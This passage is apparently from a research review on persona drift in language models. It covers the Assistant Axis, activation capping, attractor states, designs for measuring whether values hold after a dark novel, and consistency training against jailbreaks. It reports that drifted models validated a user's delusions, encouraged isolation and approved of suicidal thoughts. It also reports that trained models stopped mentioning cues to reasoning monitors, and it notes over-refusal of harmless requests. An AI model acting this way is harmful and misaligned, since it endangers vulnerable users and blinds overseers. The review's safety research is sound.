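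Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation with each model, and the messages grew more alarming as the script went on. A model that changed its approach on day 21 may have been responding to that day's message rather than to three weeks of evidence. Sending the day-21 message in a new conversation would show which it was.

### From drift to harm

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model far from the Assistant gives more harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful questions in separate runs. The model answered the harmful question more often when its first reply was further from the Assistant. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful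 answers.

Much of the remaining variation depends on which role the model has taken. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but a model playing the demon gives harmful answers more often. The axis can therefore show that a model has left its usual character, but not whether the new one is dangerous. The persona selection model would predict this, because under it the speaker's character determines the answer.

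This experiment assigned roles through explicit instructions. The evidence of harm from drift that nobody asked for consists of three case studies in which a person or another model played the user.

In one conversation, a user became convinced that they were awakening a consciousness in Qwen. Qwen hedged at first but endorsed the belief after repeated pressure, and continued to do so when the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, a user confided a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people. Qwen offered itself as a permanent companion, supported the withdrawal and missed a possible reference to suicide. In the third, Llama told an increasingly attached user that their relationship was special, and later responded approvingly to the user's suicidal thoughts. In each conversation, the projection fell as the replies got worse.

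These changes affected advice as well as tone. It is less clear that the long conversation caused them, because Lu and colleagues do not report how the models would have answered the final messages in a new chat. A model that misses a veiled reference to suicide after twenty messages might also miss it after one. Three chosen cases also can't show how often such failures happen.

A fourth case suggests that drift is easy to reverse. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who arranged insider trading, and it readily gave unethical advice. They then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. The projection returned to the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half the runs. The instruction to play a broker was still in the context, so the recovery fits the view that recent messages matter most.

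### Activation capping

Steering a model towards the Assistant all the time would alter every reply, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues instead developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has a length of 1. Suppose the projection is 2 and the threshold is 5. The difference is −3, so the formula subtracts −3v from the activation, which is the same as adding 3v, and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit on the projection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method for another purpose, writes the same operation as p′ = max(p, τ), where p is the projection.

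Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later half of each network. The threshold was the 25th percentile of projections in the sample of role-played and ordinary answers, which Lu and colleagues say is about the Assistant's own average. If so, roughly half of the Assistant's ordinary activity would also fall below the threshold and receive a small push, so the method would be less selective than it sounds.

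The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a character willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of it. Even a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of the attempts successful.

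Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not decline, and some scores rose slightly. However, the researchers chose the settings partly because those settings did well on these tests, so new tests would probably give slightly worse results.

Lu and colleagues also replayed the case studies with capping. Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and encouraged the isolated user to see other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress. The replays reused the user's original messages, which were written in response to the uncapped model. They found that this did not noticeably disrupt the conversations, but a real user who received better replies early on might never have written the later messages, or might have pushed harder.

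### Possible costs to fiction and empathy

None of the four capability tests involved writing a story. A convincing villain needs a voice unlike the Assistant's, and requests for a distinctive voice are among those that lower the projection. Capping would therefore take effect just when a novelist wants the model to sound different from usual.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reason for concern in *Many Are My Names*. They broke down the activity of Gemma 3 4B into thousands of narrow features and found two that were usually active when the model played a character or wrote a story, and rarely active otherwise. They call the state in which these features are active Immersive Simulation Mode. Suppressing the features moved the model towards the Assistant on an axis similar to that of Lu and colleagues. The characters also became simpler, and the model often began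 with an assistant's preamble, so the result read like an assistant trying to play somebody. Capping is a different intervention, but it could simplify Mara in the same way.

The likely effect on empathy is harder to judge. Danilov and colleagues found a feature that makes the model validate and comfort the user. It was active in at least 99.5% of samples, both for the Assistant and for all four characters they tested, so keeping a model near the Assistant doesn't necessarily make it cold. The emotional-intelligence test used by Lu and colleagues is also somewhat reassuring, although it tested understanding of feelings in 171 short problems, not the ability to support someone through a long conversation.

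Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, looked for separate directions in a model's activity for different aspects of supportive replies. Steering along one direction also shifted scores on the other aspects. Giving the model a persona changed its empathy scores substantially, but the directions accounted for only about 3% of the resulting change in its activity. A capped model might therefore remain supportive on average while becoming worse at a particular kind of support, which an overall score would not reveal.

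### Later tests of the axis

Danilov and colleagues also found evidence that emotional users can cause drift. When users had not asked for a story or a character, one of the immersion features was active in 4.3% of Gemma's replies. This rose to 23% when messages expressed stress and 16.2% when they expressed anger. In these replies Gemma sometimes used theatrical language and stage directions. Strong emotion had more effect when it concerned the user or the model than when it concerned someone else.

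In longer conversations, Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns, so whether the emotion builds gradually may depend on the model. Both models are small, and the researchers did not measure whether the models' advice became worse.

Ding and colleagues obtained a less favourable result with Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues studied. When they steered Qwen back towards the Assistant after a coding session, its projection recovered as intended. However, its answers did not become more assistant-like, and their score fell by 0.24 points. The axis therefore seems to reflect this kind of drift without controlling it.

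That experiment does not refute activation capping. Ding and colleagues steered at one layer by adding a fixed amount, whereas Lu and colleagues capped eight later layers. Ding and colleagues also scored whether Qwen sounded like an assistant when asked personal questions, not whether it helped with something harmful. But their result does mean that a recovered projection doesn't prove that behaviour has recovered, so anyone who uses the axis as a warning sign would also need to check the replies.

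Ding and colleagues had more success with a short exchange inserted into the conversation. In about 78 tokens, it reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and gave an example of a terse answer. This restored nearly all the models to their usual manner. The reminder also said that the model had no aesthetic preferences, so a model that then said it had no favourite language may just have been following the reminder.

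The original study is also limited because Lu and colleagues tested only three models, none of them at the frontier. They did not study models trained to reason at length before answering, and they switched off Qwen's ability to do so. The simulated users may also disclose their troubles more fluently than real people do.

### Attractor states

Models also drift when they talk to each other, and their conversations often reach similar end states from different starting points. Researchers call such an end state an attractor. The best-known example comes from conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts that more than 90% of these moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to sparse, symbolic messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that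 each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received, so a small initial tendency grows with every exchange.

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies became increasingly characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku changed relatively little and drew other models towards its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The method compares the meaning and style of replies, so a model that moves towards its partner may have picked up only a manner of speaking.

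*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) examined how such conversations affect stated beliefs. Two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!" and with no set task. Four of seven models reached spiritual bliss: Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With the dialogue still in context, the researchers then gave six of the seven a survey. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to take it. Afterwards, the models agreed more with moral relativism and with the idea that nature is conscious, and less with mechanical explanations of the world. There was no exit probe, so the models may have been answering in keeping with the dialogue.

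After mystical dialogues, every model with room to improve gave more safe responses to 300 hazardous science requests, though the gain for GPT-4.1 nano was marginal. This is the opposite of what we might expect from the evidence on the Assistant Axis. Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse more harmless requests, but Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many. The increase in safe responses was larger after dialogues that ended in bliss, but the dialogues that ended in bliss and those that didn't came mostly from different models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not measure projections on the Assistant Axis, so we don't know how far these models had drifted from the Assistant. They may have been far from it but harmless, like the angel. The spiritual content may not have caused the increase, because a long dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

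## How to measure whether values hold

A dialogue about arithmetic made DeepSeek safer, so even text with no moral content can shift a model's answers. An experiment on the revenge novel therefore needs several comparison texts that each share only some of the novel's features. The model would answer the same questions under six conditions, in a new conversation each time.

| Condition | What comes before the question | What it isolates |
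|---|---|---|
| No text | Nothing | The model's usual answers |
| Neutral text | A history of canal building, as long as the novel | Length |
| Dry summary | The novel's events and arguments in plain sentences, padded with neutral text to the same length | Facts |
| Full story | The novel | The total effect |
| Opposite moral | The novel rewritten so that Mara forgives her partner and is better for it | Direction |
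| Exit probe | The novel, then an instruction to leave it and answer as itself | What outlasts the frame |

Without padding, the summary would be far shorter than the novel, and any difference in their effects could be due to length. The experimenter should also scatter the facts through the padding, since a block of facts just before the question may have more influence than the same facts spread over thirty chapters. The rewritten novel should keep the forgery, the characters and the style, and change only what Mara does and how it turns out.

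Each condition needs three kinds of test. A judgment question might be whether it is right to get back at a colleague who took credit for someone's work. To test choices with consequences, the experimenter gives the model an email account in a simulated office, tells it to deal with the colleague, and records what it sends. Questions far from the story's subject, such as whether to tell a dying friend an unwelcome truth, show whether the novel changed more than the model's view of revenge. If those answers shift too, the model may be doing worse at everything, which a few arithmetic problems can help check.

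### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the experimenter asks the model 1,000 judgment questions once under each condition and counts how often it gives its usual answer, the one it gives most often in new conversations. The experimenter has to identify the usual answers in separate runs, because using the baseline run to define them would make the baseline too high, and every text would seem to lower it. The figures in the table are invented.

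| Text before the question | Usual answer | Change from the row above | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 80% | – | – |
| Neutral text | 76% | −4 points | Length |
| Dry summary | 73% | −3 points | Facts |
| Full story | 65% | −8 points | Narrative form |
| Full story, then exit probe | 75% | +10 points | Leaving the frame |

The full story lowers the rate of the usual answer by 15 points, of which length explains 4, facts 3 and narrative form 8. After the exit probe, the rate is still 5 points below the rate with no text. The novel is still in the context at that stage, so its length can still have an effect, and subtracting 4 points for it leaves about 1 point that persists after the story ends. The exit probe also seems to remove most of the effect of the facts, which is reasonable because the forgery happened only in the story.

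The split assumes that the effects add up. If a fact has more influence when a scene dramatises it, the extra influence appears in the table as narrative form. So does the influence of any of Mara's arguments that the summary omits, so someone who hasn't seen the results should check the summary against the novel. "Narrative form" also includes the novel's darkness, because the canal history is neither dark nor a story. Adding a cheerful novel of the same length would separate the effect of darkness from the effect of story.

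The 1-point figure is also correct only if the exit instruction has no effect of its own. Telling a model to answer as itself might bring it closer to its usual answers after any text. If the canal history followed by the same instruction gave 79%, the effect that remains after the frame ends would be 4 points instead of 1. The instruction therefore has to follow the neutral text as well.

Ding and colleagues ran a similar control on the short reminder that restored models' usual manner after coding sessions. The reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four tasks with strict formatting rules, but a placebo with the same structure and no persona content raised it just as much.

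### Noise, direction and the number of stories

Some of a model's answers would change even if it read the same text twice. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to check whether an agent keeps its character when a developer replaces the model behind it. The method uses the variation between identical runs as a floor, since any smaller change could be noise. That floor can be high. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, found that repeated measurements stayed unstable in larger models too.

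Real effects can still be distinguished from random variation in answers. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) put 100 personas through 11 life events on eight models. The events changed the personas' questionnaire answers 1.6 to 9.0 times as much as repeating the questionnaire did.

The 1-point effect in the invented example would be hard to detect. With 1,000 independent answers in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 76% and 75% is 3.8 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 14,000 answers per condition.

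A paired analysis needs far fewer, because it compares each question with itself and so removes the variation between easy and difficult questions. Suppose that 60 questions lose the usual answer after the novel and exit probe, compared with the neutral text, and 50 gain it. The net loss is 10 in 1,000, or one point, and the margin of error depends almost entirely on the questions that changed:

1.96 × √(60 + 50) / 1,000 ≈ 0.021

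That is 2.1 points, so the true effect could still be zero, but about 4,200 questions would now be enough for a one-point margin.

These counts also show why a result such as "11% of answers changed" can mislead. If the experimenter asked all 1,000 questions twice after the neutral text, 100 answers might differ, 50 in each direction. The novel would then have added only ten of the 110 changes.

The rewritten novel helps distinguish a push in one direction from general instability. If the model gives its usual answer 65% of the time after the revenge version and 66% after the forgiveness version, both down from before, it has probably become less reliable after any intense story. If the rate stays at 78% after the forgiveness version, the story's moral affects the answer.

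Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tests whether benchmark scores stay the same when problems are rephrased without changing their meaning, and finds that rephrasing helps on some problems and hurts on others. Each moral question should therefore appear in several wordings, with the same set used in every condition.

*Model vs. User* (2026) tracks the balance between two values as a single difference, and acknowledges that a shift could come from one value rising, the other falling, or both. An experimenter would have to score mercy and loyalty separately to find out whether the novel weakened mercy or strengthened loyalty.

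Twenty short novels with 50 questions each would reveal more about dark fiction in general than one novel with 1,000 questions, which would give a precise result about that novel only. *Do AI Personas Grow?* calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole personas, so that the intervals reflect differences between personas. An experiment on stories should resample whole stories for the same reason.

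### Leading questions and recognisable tests

A leading question can create the effect the experimenter is looking for. When Berczi and colleagues built Personascope, several of their early findings did not hold after they replaced leading questions with open ones. One item told a fine-tuned model to step out of character and give a description, but its wording suggested a "subordinate aide". The item scored 0.80 with that wording and 0.00 with open wording.

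Without leading questions, the rate at which Voldemort justified his claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. Among models whose persona depended on tags, the rate of acknowledging the role-play fell from 0.95 to 0.45. Leading questions had therefore exaggerated both how firmly models held a persona and how readily they admitted to playing one.

Even the current version of the exit probe in Personascope is somewhat leading, because it reminds the model that it is a language model before asking who it is. A model that answers "I'm a language model" may therefore only be repeating the question, whereas one that still answers "Voldemort" does so despite a strong hint.

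A good exit probe for the novel is to tell the model that the novel is finished and then ask what the user should do about the colleague, using the same words as in the condition with no text. This question is less leading than "Has Mara's story changed your mind about revenge?", which encourages a yes, and more open than "Should I get back at him?", which suggests retaliation.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points out that items in human questionnaires reveal what they measure, so a model can choose the desirable answer. This could hide a real shift in values, or produce a false one if the model is given a moral dilemma after a dark novel and infers that the researchers expect the novel to affect its answer.

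Personascope includes a question about whether the conversation is a test or a real deployment, though it doesn't count towards the main scores. In a story experiment, researchers should ask this question in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking it before the moral question would itself make the model suspect a test. They should then compare how often models answer "test" in each condition. If models suspect a test more often after the novel than after the canal history, part of the difference in their moral answers may come from that suspicion. Moral questions placed inside ordinary requests, such as help with an email to a colleague, should raise less suspicion.

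### Stated values and actual choices

Questionnaires take little effort to run and repeat, but they can miss changes in behaviour. Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found that models with an assigned persona kept describing themselves in line with it on questionnaires, but observers who rated the conversations saw the persona fade over time.

A researcher could also mistake a change in how a model describes itself for a change in how it behaves. *The Personality Illusion* reports that persona instructions changed models' descriptions of themselves as intended, but had little or inconsistent effect on what they did. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, changes in questionnaire answers after life events had almost no relation to changes in decisions, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105.

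Questionnaires might fail to predict language models' behaviour because they were written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with a questionnaire built around what language models do, starting from 300 items and 25 models. That questionnaire didn't predict their behaviour either.

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups on 2,460 tasks and found that a model could follow its persona closely in one type of interaction and fail to in another. The simulated office should therefore offer several kinds of decision, such as whom to email, what to reveal and whether to check the user's accusation before acting on it.

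*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) has a practical way to score such decisions. It gives the model a fixed set of options with preassigned scores, so no second model has to interpret the answer. It also repeats its questionnaire five times with the items shuffled and takes the median, which reduces the effect of question order and of single odd answers.

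A model that never changed its advice would score very well on most of these measures. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes consistency from invariance, because a stable personality can respond differently to different situations. Some questions should therefore include a new fact that ought to change the answer, such as an email proving that the colleague did the work after all. The same framework scores style separately from recommendations, disagreement and refusals, so Mara's short, cold sentences don't count as a change in advice.

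### How the effect changes with length

A dose curve plots the shift in answers against how much of the story the model has read. For the novel, the experimenter might ask the questions after 0, 10, 20 and 30 chapters, using a neutral text of the same length for comparison at each point. The curve could rise steadily, jump early and level off, or fall as the opening chapters get further back in the conversation.

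Writing a new long conversation for every question would be very expensive. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found that characters fade over long role-play, generated each dialogue once, cut it at ten points and put every test question after each cut. For a dialogue of t rounds and n cuts, the cuts fall at

kᵢ = ⌊i·t / (n − 1)⌋, for i = 0, 1, ..., n − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each question goes to a separate copy, so answering one can't affect the next.

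They also ran the same dialogues without a persona. In conversations about practical tasks, answers to general instructions eventually got worse both with and without a persona, so the persona can't have been the only cause. Without this baseline, the decline would have looked like an effect of role-play.

The baseline also showed that the characters' personality scores moved towards those of the same model with no persona, so the characters weren't just deteriorating at random. After the revenge novel, an experimenter could likewise compare the model's answers with its usual ones and with those it gives when told to speak as Mara.

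*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) measured a similar decline. Across 200 conversations, the average score for a persona fell from 27.5 to 7.6. When the researchers repeated the full persona description at three points in the conversation, the score fell less, from 26.3 to 13.2. A value assigned by an instruction at the start may therefore weaken without any pressure against it, which is a reason to test default values separately from assigned ones.

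Low drift can also be misleading if the value was never there. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,200 simulated people values taken from the World Values Survey and had them hold about 4,000 discussions. Only 2% to 7% drifted, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. The simulated people also carried summaries of past discussions instead of the full text, so the low figure is weak evidence about a novel that stays in the context word for word. In the story experiment, questions that the model doesn't answer consistently before the story need to be handled separately, since they can't show whether a value held.

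Short tests can miss effects that take time to appear. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, 2026) found that most of the human-like behaviours in the study, such as relationship-building, first occurred only after several turns.

Other effects level off quickly. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn they measured the divergence D between a model's probabilities for the next piece of text and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying true to the customer's goal. They then fitted a line to the changes from turn to turn:

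Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and the process settles around D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers repeated the customer's goal during the conversation.

The negative slope is weaker evidence than it seems. If noise makes one reading unusually high, the next will probably be lower, so b can be negative even when nothing is pulling the model back. The conversations were also short. Those in the team's other experiment, on formatting rules, had only eight turns. And the measure concerns loyalty to a customer's goal, which Dongre and colleagues distinguish from drift in values.

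A curve that levels off can still reflect a large effect, for example if the novel lowers the frequency of the usual answer to 65% by chapter three and keeps it there. *SPASM* (2026) summarises a whole conversation by the area under its drift curve, which distinguishes a model that shifts in chapter two from one that shifts in chapter twenty-nine. However, it measures how far a response's meaning moves from that of the original response, so it may count a change in mood as drift even when the model's values haven't changed.

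The curve for forgiveness may not mirror the one for revenge. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) instructed models to express particular values at particular strengths, and the responses were clearly asymmetric.

### After the story ends

An exit probe given right after the last chapter measures only the immediate effect of leaving the story. Asking again after several unrelated exchanges would show whether any remaining shift lasts. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, 62.6% to 85.3% of the changes that followed a life event were still in the same direction after three unrelated turns, depending on the model. But the personas had not been told that the event was over, so these figures measure persistence while the fiction was still in effect.

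*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines what happens when the instructions behind a persona disappear and the conversation remains. The study began with a real incident involving Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated status checks, the agent started to treat Paul as somebody else and told its user that it couldn't message Paul.

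A software fault caused the failure. Whenever a session resumed, the program kept the conversation but no longer sent the system prompt that described Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive checks gradually made the model lose the persona, but the failure never occurred in 46 trials with Paul's instructions in place at every turn.

In a planned experiment, 37 of 40 sessions without the instructions showed some failure, compared with none of the 20 sessions with them. One status check had about the same effect as fifteen. When a conversation with a person replaced the checks, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the instructions. Restoring the instructions repaired the persona in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

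Some agents chatted normally again after the user contradicted them, and seemed to have recovered. In a replication, Fraile Navarro asked such agents an open question, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions. This way of sorting the answers was chosen after coders disagreed about the original categories, which gave nearly the same result (0 of 18 compared with 15 of 17).

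A normal-sounding conversation is therefore poor evidence of whether the model is answering as itself or as Mara. After the novel, it might drop her voice and still favour her solution, or keep her clipped style and give its usual advice. The exit probe has to include the moral question as well as one about identity.

The test should also vary how the story ends. If a system prompt assigned the role of Mara, that prompt still applies after the user ends the story. One version of the test should remove the system prompt and keep the chapters, and another should keep both and add the user's request to end the story. If the model's usual answers return only when the system prompt is removed, it may have given the earlier answers because it was obeying the prompt.

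*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each agent in a group discussion as having a hidden anchor, a position that keeps pulling its answers back, and estimates the anchor separately from early and late rounds. An agent that goes along with the group while its anchor stays the same is complying, whereas a moving anchor suggests that it has internalised the group's view. This distinction can also describe what remains after the novel. Answers that return to normal at the exit probe would fit compliance, while a lasting shift would fit internalisation, though only within that conversation.

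### Judge models that have read the story

Researchers usually use another language model to score free-form advice. If this judge's input includes the whole conversation, the novel might also lead it to rate retaliation as more reasonable, and it could miss the shift it is supposed to detect. Researchers should therefore give the judge only the question and the answer, without indicating which condition they came from.

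Hiding the novel doesn't remove all of its influence, because an answer in Mara's voice can sound cruel even when it recommends a meeting with the manager. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a check that would help, designed for commercial judges that change without notice. The judge periodically rescores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled, so only a change in the judge can move the scores. For the story experiment, the set could contain the same recommendations in both a neutral and a grim style. If the judge scores the grim versions as more vengeful than people do, it is confusing tone with values.

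Asking the judge to compare answers is more reliable than asking it for a number. Kim and colleagues had several models rate how strongly a text supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. The models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value 48% of the time with these direct ratings, and 29% of the time when the scores came from rankings. Rewording the judge's instructions moved direct ratings by an average of 3.6 points and ranking scores by 2.3. In the story experiment, the judge could read one answer from the neutral condition and one from the story condition, in random order, and choose the one that leans further towards retaliation.

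Judges also make ordinary mistakes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared their judge with 250 ratings by one of the authors and found an agreement of 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose that a judge misclassifies a share e of answers in every condition. A true rate p then appears as

e + (1 − 2e)·p

With e = 0.1, the 8-point effect of narrative form in the invented example would shrink to 6.4 points. Unequal errors are worse because they can create a false effect. If the judge wrongly marks one extra answer in a hundred as vengeful after the novel, that alone would produce the 1-point effect that seemed to persist after the frame ended.

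## How to train values that hold inside a story

Developers can also train a model on the texts they use to measure a shift. If a model approves of retaliation 2 times in 100 when asked plainly and 17 times in 100 after the revenge novel, a developer can train it until the two rates match. But a novelist also needs the model to write chapter thirty-one with all of Mara's cruelty, return to its usual advice once the novelist ends the story, and change that advice if the novelist adds that the colleague has threatened to come to the house tonight.

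In the earlier notation, with x as a sincere question, c as the whole conversation and r as a plain statement of what matters in it, the goal is

p(y | x, c) ≈ p(y | x, r)

This applies only to sincere questions, so it doesn't limit the answer to "What would Mara do?" The advice can still change if there is real news about the colleague, because r includes that news.

### Consistency training

A model may refuse to help someone build a bomb and then comply when the same person asks for realistic fiction about building one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat this as a problem of consistency. The model already responds well to the plain request, so they use that response to train it:

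1. They pair each plain prompt with a wrapped version, which adds text that should make no difference. The wrapper may be a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, or a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals.
2. The model answers the plain prompt, and they keep this answer, y*, as the target.
3. They discard pairs that would teach the wrong lesson. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused when plain and granted when wrapped, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples.
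4. They train the model to give y* in response to the wrapped prompt.

If c is the wrapper, training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −log p_θ(y* | x, c), with y* sampled from p_θ₀(y | x, ∅)

θ₀ is the model's weights before training, and θ is the weights that training adjusts. The loss is small when the model is likely to give its plain answer despite the wrapper.

A second version of the method penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, over the last stretch of text they share. If a story came before a question, that stretch would be the question.

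Using the model's own answers as targets protects its other abilities. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With its own answers as targets, it scored 89.1%.

The table shows how training against jailbreaks changed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two columns give the share of jailbreaks that succeeded, and the other two give the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests the model answered.

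| Training | Jailbreaks succeeded, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks succeeded, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| On outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| On activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Training on outputs blocked most jailbreaks, but refusals of harmless requests rose from about 6% to nearly 25% on average. The harmless requests came from two sets of only 86 and 105, all picked because they look dangerous, so most users would meet far fewer refusals. Novelists might meet more than most users, because a question like "How would Mara get into his flat unseen?" also looks dangerous. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers to the training data would reduce the problem, but they didn't include any in these experiments.

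The gains against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, were smaller. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided it 67.8% of the time before training on outputs and 79.5% after. Gemini went from 86.0% to 89.2%.

### What a novel would change

A user's preference for answer B is irrelevant to a factual question, so a model can safely ignore it. A conversation about a novel is much longer and may contain facts that should affect the answer. A careless developer could take the target answer from the question alone, without the conversation, and so train the model to ignore those facts.

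Suppose the user has mentioned the colleague's threat. A sensible model then answers "get somewhere safe and call the police" with probability 0.9 and "collect evidence and see a manager" with probability 0.05. The target from the plain question is the advice about evidence, so the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. Training can cut this loss to about 0.1 by raising the probability of that advice to 0.9, which would leave the user in danger. If the developer instead samples the target from p(y | x, r), it will usually be the safety advice, whose loss is already about 0.1, so training changes little.

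Someone has to write the summary r for every story. A model that has just read the novel may write a slanted one, so people should check at least a sample. The training set also needs facts that should change the answer, and stories with opposite morals. Without these, the model can lower its loss by ignoring everything before the question. Irpan and colleagues warn that their own method could teach a model to ignore too much, and that their tests might not reveal whether it has become less attentive to detail. To preserve the model's ability to write the fiction, the developer could add requests for more chapters about Mara, with the model's own best chapters as targets.

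One personalisation method suggests that a system can learn to treat strong and weak evidence differently. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes CORE, which maintains an assistant's profile of a user. CORE revises the profile when there is solid evidence that the user's preferences have changed, and keeps it when the evidence is ambiguous or contradictory. It reduced a measure of drift from 12.6 to 10.1. The rate at which it wrote unresolved contradictions into the profile was 9.3 percentage points lower than with another method. CORE tracks a user's preferences, so these results don't show that the same approach would work for a model's own values.

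### Personas and repeated rejection

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to an immersive story in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 prompts containing harmless biographical facts about Hitler, the same kind of material that had led Llama to answer as Hitler. They used the model's answers without the facts as targets and mixed in 200 ordinary instructions. They then tested it on 44 personas, with up to 32 facts each. After training on outputs, the model no longer adopted any of the identities, including the 43 it had not been trained on, and its answers with harmless personas stayed as well behaved as before.

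None of the methods protected the model when the persona facts came after the question instead of before it, so the model may have learned to discount text in a particular position. The experiment also counted every adopted identity as a failure, even when the identity was a harmless cultural figure. A novelist who establishes Mara through several example chapters wants the model to adopt her character from the context, but this training gives it no reason to distinguish her from an unwanted persona.

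Gautam and colleagues also studied 20 turns in which a user kept rejecting the model's answers. Gemma tends to respond with what reads as distress, which another model rated from 0 to 10. The table shows how training against one problem affected the others. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model.

| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks succeeded | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
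| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy, on internal activity | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks, on outputs | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Frustration, on outputs | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training a model against frustration made it calm, but jailbreaks then succeeded 87% of the time. Continuing to work with a difficult user makes sense when the user keeps rejecting the model's answers, but not when the user asks for a weapon. A developer who trained a model to stay composed through a harrowing novel would therefore need to check that it could still refuse harmful requests.

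The jailbreak row shows that results from one experiment may not carry over to another. Training against jailbreaks did not reduce them here, but Irpan and colleagues cut the jailbreak success rate from 76.4% to 11.0% on a model of the same family and size. The two teams used different training data.

### Influence that the model stops mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have software or people check it for signs of trouble. After the revenge novel, a model might write that Mara's story shows betrayal calls for a response in kind, and a monitor could catch that.

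Standard consistency training can teach a model not to mention a cue that still influences its answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist an argument for a wrong answer. After training on outputs, the models mentioned the cue much less often on questions where adding it still switched them to the wrong answer. The target answers came from prompts without a cue, so they never mentioned one, and the models learned to leave it out too.

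Imran and colleagues propose training only the behaviour that matters. The model answers each prompt many times with and without the cue, and a classifier marks whether each answer shows the behaviour (T = 1) or not (T = 0). Each answer to the prompt with the cue then earns the reward

−(p_c − p₀) · (T − p_c)

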